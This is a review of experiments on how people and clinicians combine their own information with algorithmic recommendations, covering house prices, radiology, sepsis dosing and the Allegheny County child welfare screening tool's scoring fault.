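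Participants who know this may still average the two forecasts out of habit. The third experiment therefore used an intervention that got them to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The table suggests why this works. A participant who starts at 211 and wrongly believes that each unit of B adds 0.6 instead of 0.75 will forecast 271 for one product and 213.4 for the other. These forecasts are off by 15 and 0.6 units, much less than if the participant had averaged. The participant's mistakes about A no longer matter, because the algorithm has already accounted for A. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) had earlier proved mathematically that, when people are inconsistent, asking them for an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete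 forecast.

The reductions are large compared with the problem. If constant weighting raises error by 20% to 61%, eliminating it would lower error by 17% to 38%. The figures come from separate experiments and may not have the same baseline, but they suggest that a plain list of inputs removes a good part of the bias. Such a list is also among the easiest explanations to provide, since the developer doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings.

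### Three hidden facts about a house

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on house prices, with a less encouraging result. The researchers recruited 664 adults in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and social media. They paid each participant $6, and the most accurate tenth another $6. Participants estimated the prices of 24 houses taken from sales records in Ames, Iowa, but the researchers did not tell them where the houses were.

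For each house, participants saw eight facts and a price estimate from a model that used only five of them. The researchers had withheld from the model the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the building's materials and finish. Without these facts the model was 69.77% accurate by their measure, compared with 80.63% for a version, never shown to participants, that used all eight. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts would have raised the estimate for half and lowered it for the rest. Otherwise participants could have done well by always guessing above the model.

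Some of the hidden facts improved the model's accuracy more than others. Giving the model the materials rating raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the number of bathrooms added nearly 5 more. The type of heating added less than 1 point, even though it predicted price well on its own, because the other facts already captured most of the same information.

Holstein and colleagues compared three groups. The first was told nothing about what the model lacked. The second received a single message, before the first house, naming the three missing facts. The third received the same message plus a reminder with every house, which highlighted the missing facts in yellow and suggested taking them into account. All three groups practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each estimate, and then estimated another 12 without feedback.

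The constant reminders changed how people reached their estimates. When the researchers tried to reconstruct each person's estimates from the model's prediction and the three hidden facts, they found that constant reminders cut the unexplained variation by almost half. The drop came entirely from participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. Without constant reminders, many of them largely ignored the model and worked out a price from all eight facts. One who had received the single message wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because they lacked information. With the constant reminders, experienced participants were more likely to start from the model's estimate and adjust it. One described assuming that the model was "taking an average stance" on what it didn't know, then moving the price up or down, which is close to the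 method that worked best in the demand experiments. Among less experienced participants, constant reminders increased the influence of the materials rating, the most informative of the hidden facts.

However, none of this made the estimates significantly more accurate. On average, all three groups' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,500 without any message, $15,600 with the single message and $20,200 with constant reminders. The difference of about $2,800 between constant reminders and no message could easily be due to chance, though the study does not rule out a small benefit.

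The single message seems to have made less experienced participants perform worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it reduced their trust in the model without helping them use it, whereas constant reminders kept participants' doubts focused on the three missing facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The estimated harm is just under two standard errors from zero and is one of six comparisons between a group with messages and the group without. The analysis also allows for differences between houses but not between people, although each person made 12 of the estimates. Someone who guesses high on one house will probably guess high on others, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published standard errors indicate.

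### Why naming the missing facts helped in one study and not the other

Participants in both studies were told what information the model had or lacked, yet only Balakrishnan and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy. The most likely reason is that Holstein's participants could work out much of the answer without help. They practised on 12 houses and saw the true price next to the model's estimate for each one, so they could notice that the model guessed too low for well-finished houses. One participant in the group without messages had learned to estimate above the model when a house's ratings were higher than 6 and below it when they were lower. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the hidden facts. In the group without messages, the number of bathrooms and the materials rating already substantially influenced people's estimates, which left less for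 a message to improve.

Feedback may also have corrected mistakes that the messages caused. During practice, less experienced participants who received messages gave more weight to the type of heating, presumably because the message had mentioned it. The effect disappeared in the later houses, probably because they had learned by then that knowing the type of heating helped little. If they had never seen the true prices, they might have kept adjusting for a fact that the model had mostly captured already. Hospitals and courts seldom provide feedback this fast, so a list of missing inputs could do both more good and more harm there than in Holstein's experiment.

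Holstein and colleagues also suggest that people could examine eight facts without help, and that messages might be more useful where there are hundreds, as there are for workers who screen calls to child maltreatment hotlines. This makes sense, but it can't explain the difference between the two studies, because feature transparency helped in the demand task, which had only two features.

The tasks also differed in how hard the missing information was to use once people knew about it. In the demand task, a single number was missing, and a higher number always meant more demand. In the house task, participants had to put a dollar value on three facts, and the model had already captured most of what one of them, the type of heating, revealed. People could know that the model had no bathroom count without knowing how much a second bathroom was worth in an unnamed town, after allowing for the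 age of the house, so the message may have shown them what was missing without helping them adjust for it.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which reason matters most. A direct test would use one task and vary only the feedback or only the number of features. Holstein and colleagues call for experiments of this kind.

Their study is also only a weak test of correlation neglect, the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. Participants did not seem to count heating twice, but they had little opportunity to, because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating. A better test would hide from the model a fact that varies a lot from case to case and that the model already captures indirectly. In practice, designers often could not identify such facts, because the data do not include them.

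### Extra information in a photograph

In both experiments, the private information was an entry in a table. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), it was a photograph of a property. The model estimated the property's price from tabular data, and participants saw both the estimate and the photograph. Person and model together were more accurate than either alone. The researchers note that this is unusual, since in the vast majority of earlier studies the team did worse than the model alone.

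Hemmer and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a team could gain and how much of that it achieves. In their example, a model and a person each make the same 25 decisions. The model gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. If the team chose the right answer whenever either of them gave it, it would avoid 8 of the model's 13 errors. The researchers call these 8 the inherent potential. The other 5 are the collaborative potential, because the team can avoid them only by combining information from both into an answer that neither gave. For example, a doctor who knows the patient's history and a model that has analysed the scan might each be wrong alone but reach the right diagnosis together.

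The achieved gain is the number of errors the better member makes alone minus the number the team makes. If the team makes 9 errors, the gain is 4, or 31% of the potential. This is a net gain. In the example, the team takes 3 correct answers from the person and finds 3 that neither had, but it gets 2 wrong that the model had right.

The same calculation shows that constant weighting can leave a participant worse off than having no algorithm. For the two products in the table above, the participant's own guesses miss by 11 on average and the algorithm's forecasts by 39. Switching to the algorithm for the second product would reduce the participant's average error to 4.5. Going halfway to the algorithm's forecast both times would raise it from 11 to 23.5, so the gain is negative. The algorithm would have helped on two products with small values of B.

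In the property experiment, the photograph increased both the inherent potential and the gain that teams achieved. In a second experiment by the same researchers, people and models classified images with the same information, and the teams again did better than either member because the two sides differed in ability and made different mistakes. An improvement in team accuracy therefore does not prove that people used private information. To test that, researchers have to vary who has the information, as in the property experiment.

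The editors' introduction describes eight experiments by Flicker (2025) on managers who have private information about demand, in some cases from images or sounds. Flicker has managers forecast demand, corrects the forecast for their usual biases and calculates the order quantity from the result. This consistently did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. The managers had useful information but were poor at turning it into a decision, which is also what Balakrishnan and colleagues found.

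### Explaining the difference between two sources

A preregistered experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested the reverse case, in which the AI system adds information to people's judgment. Participants estimated house prices alone and then again with an AI system's help. Of two similarly accurate systems, one had more information that people's own estimates did not already reflect. With that system's help and no explanation, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a standard feature attribution made no difference (5.88 points). When participants also saw an explanation of what the system added to human judgment, the error fell by 6.94 points.

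The improvement of about one point is modest, but the pattern fits the demand experiments. Explaining to participants how the model's information differed from theirs improved accuracy, but explaining how the model reached its estimate did not. The experiment is less informative about overrides because it concerned what the system could add to the person's knowledge, whereas a nurse needs to know what their own knowledge could add to the system's.

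Explaining such differences may not be enough if people overrate what they know. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions and found that they responded too little when the AI was confident. It attributes most of this effect to people overestimating the precision of their own information, and less of it to doubts about the AI. The pattern could look like constant weighting, since someone who always goes halfway will move too little towards a confident and accurate prediction. A list of the AI's inputs would not correct people's overestimate of their own information, and might even strengthen it by giving them a respectable reason to prefer their own view.

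Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy for their task is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The policy would be risky where people have important information the model lacks, because automating the confident cases would remove the only person who could notice what is missing. A model calculates its confidence from its inputs, so it can be very confident about a patient whose most important symptom nobody has entered.

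These experiments mostly measure the accuracy of people's final answers, but scrutability also concerns whether people recognise a mistake. In an earlier experiment that came closer to testing this, Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown gave people written justifications for a model's predictions in a financial task (*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, 2017). The justifications drew on knowledge of the subject and were meant for readers with no training in machine learning. They significantly improved people's ability to tell whether a prediction was correct, which is very nearly the test that Reiter later proposed. But the justifications also supplied background knowledge, so some of the improvement may have come from what people learned from them rather than what they already knew.

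### From house prices to hospital wards

In the demand and house price experiments, the researchers put B or the number of bathrooms on the screen at the moment of decision, so participants did not have to discover their private information. A nurse, by contrast, has to look at the patient, notice the grey skin and connect it with an estimate on a computer that may be in another room. The experiments therefore measure how well people use a fact already in front of them, and a clinic could do much worse if its staff are too busy to look. Experiments with photographs and sounds come closer to real perception, but the researcher still chooses the cue and presents it when it is needed.

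Prompts may also work less well for impressions than for concrete features such as bathrooms. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which people who tried to write down their criteria switched to ones that were easier to express but less reliable. They also point out that a doctor may read the emotional state of some patients better than others, such as those who share the doctor's cultural background. A reminder to consider such impressions could make decisions less fair, even if it left average accuracy unchanged.

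Participants can also adjust a numerical forecast partway, which many real decisions don't allow. Suppose the software estimates a patient's risk at 5%, and grey skin should raise this to 24%. A nurse who adjusts halfway estimates 14.5%. In a forecasting task, this would count as a partial success because the adjustment is in the right direction. But if the treatment threshold is 20%, the patient goes untreated, just as if the nurse had not noticed the grey skin. If the software had instead estimated 10% and the correct risk were 40%, adjusting halfway would give 25% and lead to the right decision. Average forecasting error is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions a bias would change.

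Participants in Holstein's experiment considered only 24 houses, and every house came with three facts that the model lacked. Someone who sees hundreds of recommendations a month, nearly all of them sound, may stop looking for omissions. A short experiment in which the model always lacks information can't measure whether this happens. Participants also risked little by disagreeing with the model, since they could lose at most a $6 bonus and didn't have to defend an override to a supervisor or a patient's family.

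It is also unclear whether professionals would do better or worse than these participants. Only about 170 of Holstein's 664 participants counted as experienced, and their experience was in browsing homes online, not valuing them for a living. Even this modest experience changed how people responded to reminders. Doctors probably have much better private information than house-hunters, but if they overrate it as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did, they will also override sound recommendations more confidently.

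## Experiments with clinicians who receive wrong recommendations

Clinicians have training that house-hunters and online forecasters lack, so they may be better at catching a system's mistakes. In most experiments with clinicians, researchers attach a wrong recommendation to an X-ray or a case record and count how many clinicians follow it. The system has analysed the same X-ray or record, so a clinician who catches the mistake has read it better than the system did. These experiments therefore don't test whether clinicians can catch a mistake using information the software never received, as the nurse who sees grey skin in the hospital example has to.

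In some trials, clinicians read about the patient's symptoms while the system analyses only an image. If every clinician reads about the symptoms, the trial cannot show how much this information helps them catch the system's mistakes. To measure that, researchers have to give the information to some clinicians and withhold it from others, and few have done so.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

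In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists saw each patient's chest X-ray with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used no other information.

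A patient's history can settle a diagnosis that an X-ray leaves open. For example, a hazy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, and if there is no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The system can detect the patch but receives no information about the cough.

Most of the radiologists assessed 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients four times, once under each condition, with sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI predictions and then with them. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated a probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the averaged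 opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

Access to the history reduced the average error by 4%. The AI predictions did not significantly change it, although the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did influence the radiologists, narrowing the gap between their estimates and the system's by 18%. Predictions that confidently ruled out a finding made the radiologists more accurate, but predictions in the middle of the range made them less accurate, and the two effects cancelled out. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

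The 4% is modest, and some of it may be an artefact. The five specialists had also read the history, and having the same notes may partly explain why radiologists who saw it agreed with them more. Still, this is direct evidence that clinicians have useful information that an image model lacks. But the history did not help radiologists use the system, since the AI predictions had about the same effect with and without it.

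To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who correctly combined the AI prediction with their own reading would have b and d both equal to 1, and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for what they had already seen. The best-fitting estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. With a b of 0.26, an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only about 2. The radiologists also showed the correlation neglect described earlier, behaving as if the prediction were independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray.

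Giving the system too little weight only wastes some of its value, but correlation neglect can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the risk at 60%, and the system puts it at 30%. Treated as an independent opinion, 30% is evidence for the disease, because it is three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 67%. But the system's figure also reflects the shadow. If the system usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays with such a shadow, then 30% is evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should lower the estimate.

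Agarwal and colleagues told all the radiologists that the system used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and checked that they understood. This is feature transparency, which helped in the demand experiments. It may have helped here too, but the study could not test this without a comparison group that didn't receive it. It did not stop the double counting, because the radiologists still had to judge how much of what they saw in the image was already in the prediction.

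*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in an experiment with verbal rather than numerical AI recommendations. Its estimates suggest that people give a system more weight when they believe it is accurate and less when they are confident in their own view. Neither that belief nor that confidence depends on whether the system has missed something in the particular case.

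Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, either the radiologist or the system should decide most cases alone. A milder remedy is to withhold the system's least certain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm overall but led them to miss more conditions (false negatives).

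### Mistakes in images that both sides can see

When researchers plant errors in shared material, many clinicians follow them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with the help of an AI system that was deliberately wrong on 12. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the system was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with planted errors. The gap between the figures for right and wrong advice includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm.

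Wrong advice from people can have this effect too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whichever label it had.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. The explanations showed on the patient's X-ray what had influenced the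 model.

Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions from a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI help. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate this loss of accuracy. Explanations are better suited to exposing bias than many other errors, because the flaw recurs and an accurate explanation could reveal it. They seem even less likely to help users notice that the model lacks information, because every input they display may be correct.

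Image explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the researchers also highlighted the areas that had influenced the model. The increase from adding the highlights was not significant.

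### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong recommendation. This risk seems to depend on the explanation's form and accuracy.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that explaining AI recommendations with a simple list of features did not make them more persuasive. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some cases came with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and an explanation. The AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and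 85 with one. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow them, which casts doubt on studies that only ask clinicians for their opinions.

Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure influence on doctors but not whether explanations helped them catch mistakes. The explanation was also poorly suited to catching mistakes. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group, and the explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor deciding whether to override the recommendation would need to see the features on which the patient differs most from that average, because those are the reasons the group's dose might be wrong.

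Written explanations had a stronger effect in an experiment by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024). They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, and for each X-ray an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. The researchers chose the cases so that 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the system, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter with both.

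Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the suggestion was right. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. When a wrong suggestion came with a largely correct written explanation, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with it than when it came with none. Across all wrong suggestions, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

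Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate. Poor heat maps helped participants notice when a suggestion was wrong. Combining text with a heat map worked best when good suggestions had good explanations and bad suggestions had bad ones. In those cases, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation.

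Omissions are likely to produce the opposite combination, a correct explanation with a wrong recommendation. A system that has no record of the patient's cough can describe the patch on the lung accurately and still name the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the explanation against the X-ray will find no error. Kayser and colleagues did not test omissions, but their result suggests that a fluent and accurate account of the available evidence could make a doctor less likely to ask what is missing.

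Language models produce such text easily, but a trial can show that they help doctors without showing whether doctors catch their mistakes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial from late 2023, gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual resources and scored their diagnoses on up to six written cases. This design measures the effect of access to the model, but measuring scrutability would also require controlling when the model is wrong.

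### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed doctors how patients fared after treatment, evidence that the AI system had not used. Across two experiments, 223 doctors recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

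In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. As a result, about five fewer patients recovered in each doctor's low-sensitivity group than in the other group, on average. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

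The drug had no effect in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the other group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 0.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
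| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, by label | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both labels | 50 | 0 |

Because the doctors trusted the labels, they saw less of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover on their own. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the doctors' own choices created it within an hour. In both experiments, the ratings for the highly sensitive group were also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have answered with that figure and ignored the patients they had not treated.

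Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested, so they may have assumed it had. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The concession has some statistical support, because one session could not rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Even if the drug works equally well in both groups, a doctor who treats 27 patients in one and 17 in the other will see recovery rates at least 14 percentage points apart about a third of the time.

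Chance does not explain the second result, because a typical doctor treated about 35 of the 60 patients and left 25 untreated, which is enough to tell a worthless drug from one that raises recovery by 50 percentage points. But people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, so this mistake is not mainly about AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that they did not attribute to AI. The experiments show that a label can shape what doctors learn from their own patients, but they do not show that an AI label does this more than any other.

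The doctors also lacked the kind of immediate evidence the nurse had, such as a patient's grey skin. No single recovery contradicted a label, so a doctor could see the pattern only by keeping a tally across dozens of patients, and the screen did not display one. A hospital could compile the tally automatically so that doctors would not have to detect this kind of mistake from memory.

### Rejecting advice from a system that is usually right

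In the experiments with planted errors, the advice is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead used a system that made only its own errors and was right on 95 of 100 photographs of eardrums. Three professors and ten trainee doctors diagnosed the photographs, first alone and then, three months later, with the system's suggestions. The system gave no explanations or confidence scores. The doctors saw the same photographs as the system, so they had no information that it lacked.

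The suggestion conflicted with the doctor's original diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Doctors were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they accepted the suggestion, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. The rejections look like poor judgment, which fits the warning by Meehl and his colleagues.

However, the published counts can also be used to estimate how well the doctors distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. The table gives ranges because the counts leave a few cases ambiguous.

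| Suggestions that conflicted with the doctor's original diagnosis | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 379 | 64 to 69 |
| Suggestion was wrong | 16 | 35 to 40 |

The doctors accepted about 85% of the roughly 445 right suggestions and only about 30% of the roughly 55 wrong ones, so they were fairly good at telling them apart. Yet only 33 of their 104 rejections were correct, because right suggestions were so much more common. A hospital that looked only at that figure would conclude that its doctors could not recognise bad advice, although they recognised most of it. With the system's help, the doctors were right 90% of the time, compared with 95% if they had accepted every suggestion.

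The system's wrong recommendations sometimes led doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis. In 41 to 46 assessments, the doctor was originally right and the system was wrong, and the doctor changed to a wrong diagnosis in 13 of them. Doctors also changed another 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the system's recommendation matched their original answer. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary inconsistency between two readings three months apart, and some of the 13 may have the same cause.

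Junior trainees were right less often than more experienced doctors when they rejected a suggestion (8 of 48 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior trainees and 11 of 26 for professors). These are small numbers from one hospital, and the researchers included only photographs on which two specialists agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The results do not show how often the same doctors would have been right if they had also known, for example, that the patient had recently lost some hearing.

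### From written cases to the bedside

Hypothetical cases let researchers control exactly what each clinician knows, show different advice about the same patient, and compare the answers with a known standard. They therefore work well for testing whether wrong advice or a particular explanation changes decisions. They are much less useful for estimating how often clinicians catch mistakes at work, because that rate depends heavily on the case and circumstances.

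Two experiments on sepsis had very different results from the mammogram experiment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who received plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received a less prescriptive form of advice did worse than those given plain recommendations, choosing the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation may have prompted physicians to reconsider their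 own assessment. But all three groups in the experiment received some kind of advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done as well without any.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a patient mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses for six patients before seeing a recommendation for each that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the recommendations were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous ones, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are also counted.

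The dangerous doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, so doctors in a hospital would probably stop fewer than 83% of subtler mistakes. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At that rate, on a ward where one recommendation in 100 was dangerous, they would stop about 35 safe ones for every dangerous one. Stopping a safe recommendation takes time, though it may do no harm when several doses are reasonable. Doctors would probably stop fewer recommendations as they came to trust the system.

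Half the doctors also provided usable eye-tracking data. They looked more at the AI screen when the recommendation was dangerous, but no more at the explanations on it, and they did not look back at the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have compared the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen. If so, asking doctors for their own decision first may help them catch dangerous advice more than adding an explanation would, though the experiment did not compare the two.

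Even this simulation could not reproduce a busy ward, where a doctor has other patients waiting and may see the recommendation before examining the patient. In written cases, as in the house price experiments, participants also receive facts that they would otherwise have to find. The radiology experiment therefore measured the value of a history that somebody had already taken and written down.

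Clinicians' behaviour can also change over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after a hospital system began flagging possible pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Among those who disagreed with the system most, disagreement first fell and later rose again, so an experiment that ended after the first few weeks would have recorded only the fall. The paper suggests that these radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to their own judgment.

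## A scoring error at the Allegheny County child welfare hotline

After Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk scoring tool at its child maltreatment hotline in August 2016, a software fault often caused the tool to show workers wrong scores for real families. The workers could still look up the correct information themselves. The fault made it possible to study how they react to false scores, which would be unethical to test deliberately. The workers' decisions often fitted the correct score better than the one on the screen, but it is much less clear that they noticed anything was wrong.

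### What workers heard and what the software scored

A call to the hotline leads to a referral, the county's term for a report about one or more children. The worker who takes the call hears the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to screen the referral in, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The law requires the county to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse. The county decides whether to investigate others, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These discretionary cases made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

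Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version used more than 100 facts about each child, from sources such as child welfare files, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. It estimated the risk that a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. It turned each risk into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker saw only the highest score for any child on the referral.

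The software labelled a referral a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's removal score was 18 or more, but workers could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The first version of the tool did not use the allegation itself, because the county thought workers could weigh that on their own. Every worker therefore had information about every referral that the tool did not use.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

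The fault gave workers a second kind of private information. Some of the software's live database queries returned zero when the correct answer was a larger number or a "yes". The county later explained that some queries had searched the tables where data would eventually be stored instead of the temporary tables that held it during the call. The software might therefore count no earlier reports for a family that had six, while a worker who opened the family's file could see all six.

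De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with corrected scores that analysts calculated afterwards. The comparison covered the 11,802 referrals that had a score and where workers had a choice.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives detailed counts for a slightly different set of 10,946 referrals. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in 22%. Most errors were small, but they often affected the mandatory label, which was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it.

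### How workers responded to the wrong scores

Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the software, the two shares would have been the same. Referrals that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

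The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. But the follow-up found only 41 mistaken labels, so the nine-point difference amounts to about four referrals, and the margin of error around the 57% runs from roughly 42% to 72%.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared these 41 referrals with others that had similar corrected scores but no label. Workers seemed more likely to screen in the mislabeled referrals, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. The researchers regard this as only a hint of automation bias because the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Workers may have resisted mistaken labels more than justified ones but still given them too much weight.

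In most of the overrides, the software had calculated the label correctly. If the 2020 percentages are applied to the follow-up's counts, workers screened out roughly 320 referrals that displayed the label, and the label was a mistake in about 18 of them. The county thinks workers screened out too many. It says many of these referrals involved older children with long histories, whose current allegations did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that such children did face a higher risk of serious injury. However, a worker who has heard the call may have good reason to think a particular child is safe, and even a correctly calculated score may not reflect that reason.

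### Whether workers noticed the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were able to identify cases in which the risk was underestimated. Their data are also consistent with workers never suspecting an error. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but one has six earlier reports that the software read as zero. A worker who reads both files may screen in that family because six reports are worrying, without knowing that its score should have been 18 or even looking at the displayed score.

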